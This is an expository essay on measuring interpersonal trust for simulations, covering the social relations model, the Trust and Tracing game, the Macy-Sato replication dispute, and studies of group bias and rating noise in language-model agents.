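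Instead of questioning a whole town, researchers could collect ratings from many small teams, estimate how much each part varies, and have a program draw the effects for a larger society with the same variation. The program should not draw them all independently, because ratings can reveal two kinds of reciprocity, which Locke describes. Dyadic reciprocity means that if Irene is unusually wary of Nadia, Nadia tends to be unusually wary of Irene. Generalised reciprocity means that people who distrust others in general also tend to attract distrust. In the office above it is negative, because Peter distrusts people most and attracts the least distrust, while Ruth distrusts people least and attracts the most. A larger society also contains many pairs who have never met, and ratings from teams of colleagues are a poor guide to those pairs.

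### Getting usable ratings

People may be unwilling to put their distrust of a colleague in writing, especially in a team so small that the colleague could guess who wrote it. Some will give a milder rating, and others will leave the space blank. The missing ratings are likely to be the harshest ones, so even a few blanks can noticeably lower the measured distrust. If Peter declines to rate Ruth, the average distrust she receives falls from 6.67 to 5.5, his own average falls by the same amount, and the group mean falls from 4 to about 3.5. A simulation that started from these figures would begin with too much trust. Letting people pay to avoid depending on a colleague might get around some of this reluctance, but only if their choices stay private.

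Raters also use scales differently. Peter's rater effect of +2 could mean that he is suspicious, or only that he tends to give high ratings. A researcher could also ask him to rate his colleagues' tidiness. If those ratings are high too, the +2 probably reflects his habit of rating high.

The relationship effects are the hardest part to measure. Locke points out that with only one rating for each pair, a researcher cannot separate a real relationship effect from random error, such as Irene being in a bad mood when she rated Nadia. The researcher can address this by collecting more ratings, either at several team meetings or with several trust scales. But trust changes between meetings, and if Nadia apologises to Irene in the meantime, the analysis will count a real improvement in Irene's trust as error. Using several scales on the same day avoids that problem, provided that the scales measure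 the same thing, which is seldom certain for trust.

Even perfect ratings need converting into the model's units. Alves and Caticha's update rule requires the chance that a speaker reverses the truth. Dividing Peter's 9 for Ruth by ten would give a chance of 0.9 and a distrust field of about 1.28. Ruth's 0 for Nadia would become complete certainty that Nadia never reverses the truth, a field of minus infinity. A rating of 5 would mean the colleague's answers are no better than coin tosses, although the rater may have meant "I have no opinion". The agent must also store its uncertainty. A field of 1.28 could come from a μ of 1.28 with no uncertainty or from a μ of 1.81 with a variance of 1, and the second agent's estimate would change much faster. It would be better to ask people how many of a colleague's next ten answers they expect to be wrong, and how sure they are.

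### Matching the behaviour of a whole group

Modellers can avoid these difficulties by comparing what simulated and real groups do, without measuring anybody's trust. Researchers did this with the Trust and Tracing game, originally a tool for studying how people handle trust and deceit in supply chains. Between 12 and 25 players trade sealed envelopes that represent food of high or low quality. The envelopes pass from producers to middlemen, retailers and consumers, and only the producers know what is inside. A buyer can believe the seller or ask a tracing agency to check, and the agency fines sellers who lied. Not tracing is therefore close to trust as Perret and colleagues use the word, to mean reduced monitoring.

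*Agent-Based Simulation of the Trust and Tracing Game for Supply Chains* (Tykhonov, Jonker and colleagues, 2008) describes how groups of people played the game. Dutch groups tended to forget about tracing, which gave producers a good chance to cheat. American groups traced every lot at first and moved to spot checks once they had established relationships. Players who already knew and trusted each other started trading sooner, traced less, and were more indignant when they later learned they had been deceived.

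In the simulation, each agent stores a trust value for every partner, from 0 for complete distrust to 1 for complete trust, with 0.5 for complete uncertainty. Recent dealings affect this value most, and a bad experience can affect it more than a good one. A buyer is more likely to trace when it trusts the seller less. The simulation's results were consistent with all five hypotheses the researchers tested, which they drew from the human games and from economic theory.

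Some of these tests were easy to pass. Tykhonov and colleagues programmed distrustful buyers to trace more and avoid risky purchases, so raising the agents' starting trust was almost certain to increase the share of high-quality goods sold and reduce tracing. When they raised it from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1, high-quality goods rose from 43 to 47 and then 55 per cent of sales, and the share of uncertified high-quality purchases that buyers traced fell from 74 to 37 and then 6 per cent.

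A test with mixed groups is more informative. Opportunistic agents, who want high quality at a good price and accept some risk, traded either with quality-minded agents, who will pay for certainty, or with thrifty agents, who want low prices and avoid risk. There were 114 deceptions in the games with quality-minded agents and 23 in those with thrifty ones, though all the agents were equally dishonest. This is probably because thrifty agents buy few high-quality goods without a certificate, so there are few chances to cheat them. Human groups had shown the same difference, and no single rule in the program produces it directly.

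Tykhonov and colleagues compared only the direction of these effects, and only for whole games, because their data did not let them check individual players. Very different sets of trust values can produce the same total. If half the buyers trace 74 per cent of the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is 37 per cent, the same as if every buyer traced 37 per cent of the time. The study of simulated judges, which worked backwards from votes to trust, has the same weakness.

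### When the learning rule decides the answer

Laboratory and survey research suggests that Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers, which is surprising if Japan's collectivist culture encourages trust. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed that Americans had developed the "social intelligence" to judge which strangers deserve trust. In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato used an agent-based model to explore why Japanese people might not have developed it, and their answer was that Americans move around more.

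The model's 1,000 agents live in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. They can trade with neighbours or enter an open market, which has more potential partners but also more strangers. An agent that distrusts its partner declines the exchange. It can trust only agents it knows, or judge partners by imperfect signs of their character. Agents learn from their own results and copy successful neighbours. Macy and Sato reported that trust in strangers was highest when mobility was moderate, and they warned that too much mobility could make trust collapse in the United States.

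Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, rebuilt the model from its published description, which left some points unclear, such as whether newcomers trust their new neighbours. In their version, moderate mobility increased trust in strangers, but they could not reproduce the collapse. Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, answered that these results supported their explanation of the difference between the two countries even better than their original results did. They described their simulations as "existence proofs", which show how mobility could explain the difference but not that it does.

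They supplied the source code, which Will (2009) used in *Resolving a Replication That Failed* to reproduce the original results closely. He also found a rule in the code that the article did not mention. Agents who moved did not revise their tendency to enter the market until they had spent at least one full round in the new neighbourhood. Will thought this was probably a programming error. When he removed the rule, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers.

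Macy and Sato accepted the correction in 2010 but not the conclusion. Will had kept the learning rate at its maximum of 1. When they halved it, so that each outcome changed an agent's behaviour half as much, mobility again affected trust in strangers, which nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, then fell as mobility rose further. They argue that agents who learn too fast settle into cooperating with their neighbours before they have learned to judge strangers, and then abandon the market.

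This is a reasonable account of what happens in the model, but nobody measured how fast Americans or Japanese people learn from being cheated. Whether mobility affects trust depends on the learning rate, which Macy and Sato chose after seeing that an earlier value gave no effect. They consider the new result more realistic because real mobility rates are below 0.3 in all OECD countries, but that comparison also requires deciding how much real time one round represents. They set out to explain why one country trusts strangers more than another, and that single difference is not enough evidence to choose between learning rates. Repeated ratings could help, because the change in a person's trust after each good or bad deal would give an estimate of the learning rate.

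Readers can now run the model with or without the disputed rule, since both versions are in the Computational Model Library's *Replicating the Macy & Sato Model*.

### Asking language-model agents and watching what they do

Language-model agents remove some of the practical obstacles. A researcher can ask each agent to rate all the others, observe how it treats them, and restore the same history to ask again.

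An early approach was to have language models play the trust game. Xie and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), varied what they told the investor about the trustee, and most of the models they tested sent more money to women than to men. In the social relations model, this is a target effect that comes from a label. The amount sent also reflects generosity, so the models may have been more generous to women without expecting more money back.

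Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, gave their agents profiles from the World Values Survey, including country, age and social class, and had them play the trust game. Agents with more education or a higher social class sent more with each of two language models. But the average amount sent differed between the models, which makes it hard to use as a measure of a society's level of trust.

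A larger simulation doesn't solve this either. As Guan and colleagues increased the number of agents, the gap between younger and older investors became clearer and the margin of error shrank. A small margin shows that the language model would give nearly the same average again, but people might give a different one. The trustee was also anonymous, so the amounts can help to estimate rater effects but not how much a particular agent distrusts another.

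Repeated measurements also show how noisy language models are. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), agents played a social-deduction game, in which players try to identify hidden opponents. The agents voted and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 10. In the control comparison, 16.0 per cent of votes changed and trust ratings moved by 0.62 points on average. Making speakers more blunt or more polite added little to either figure. A modeller who asked each agent only once might mistake variation of this size for a real difference between relationships.

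The wording of a task can matter more. Chen measured how much past dealings increased agents' favouritism when they had to give up something to give points away. For GPT-4.1 mini, the increase was 3.8 points out of ten with the original prompt and about zero when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. The stronger models showed the effect with every wording.

Ratings can also be missing because a language model declines to answer. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game about two urns in which language models received reports from people described in different ways. The researchers recorded whether a model assessed a reporter at all separately from how much it trusted that reporter. Among the reporters the models assessed, those described as Black received slightly more trust. An average of those answers would hide the disadvantage the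 researchers were looking for, which was that the models disregarded some reporters altogether.

What an agent says about trust need not match what it does. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* compared eight language models' answers to direct questions about trust with their choices after seeing how an expert and an algorithm had performed. As the title indicates, the biases were inconsistent. Chen found that when a member of an agent's group had a success or a scandal, the agent changed what it said but not how it divided points with the rest of the group. A modeller therefore has to choose the measurement that fits the number the model stores:

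| Measurement | What it mainly captures | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that another agent's judgement is sound, which Caticha and colleagues used | A belief about reliability | Doubts about skill and about motive |
| Trust rating from 1 to 10 | A general attitude | What the agent takes "trust" to mean |
| Money sent in a trust game | The act of relying | Generosity and attitude to risk |
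| Vote against a player | A suspicion that the player is an opponent | Strategy |
| Points divided between two others | Favouritism | Ideas of fairness |

Only the estimated chance comes close to the distrust variable in Caticha and colleagues' own model.

### Bias that a count of actions misses

Lee's simulation with the invented groups Kappa and Tilon uses yet another measure, which the program calculates from the agents' actions by fixed rules. The agents never state how much they trust each other. The program then shows each agent its current trust values, which can influence what the agent does next.

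Lee's score thus records friendly and hostile acts, not an agent's belief about whether another agent is reliable. A compliment or an act of cooperation also raises trust in both directions, so an agent that compliments another comes to "trust" it more. Any measure of reciprocity between pairs of agents in the resulting table would partly reflect this rule. Lee therefore treats the gap in trust between groups as a product of the simulation, and the agents' choice of whom to treat well as better evidence about the language models.

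An auditor who only counted compliments and criticisms would miss those choices. The program picked partners at random, so agents could discriminate only in how they treated the partner they were given. About 85 per cent of the Llama model's actions were compliments, and making the group labels visible changed the share of any type of action by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the agents complimented their own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other, or in roughly 91 per cent of actions towards their own group and 79 per cent towards the other. The gap was larger for the Qwen3 model, which was 15.8 points more likely to cooperate with its own group and 30.1 points more likely to take a neutral action towards the other.

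Such differences built up over the 500 turns, and the gap in trust was still growing at the end. Repeating the labels throughout the prompt strengthened the bias but was not necessary to produce it. When Lee showed only the labels of the agent and its current partner, between 34 and 80 per cent of the original gap remained, depending on the model. Scarcity did not widen the gap, although Lee had expected it might. When agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their turns, Qwen3's gap fell from 0.100 to 0.062.

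Lee suggests that meaningful labels, such as nationality, would produce a larger bias than invented ones. That is plausible for the small models in the simulation, but companies may have trained larger models to avoid bias based on meaningful labels. Chen's newest models hardly reacted even to a bare invented label.

A simple audit fails here, but an auditor who knew which label to check would find the bias at once by sorting the same log by the recipient's label. An auditor who didn't know the label could arrange the log as a round-robin table of how each agent treated every other, then remove the rater and target effects, which are each agent's general friendliness and popularity. Favouritism between equal groups would remain among the relationship effects, as blocks of agents who treat each other better than those two effects predict.
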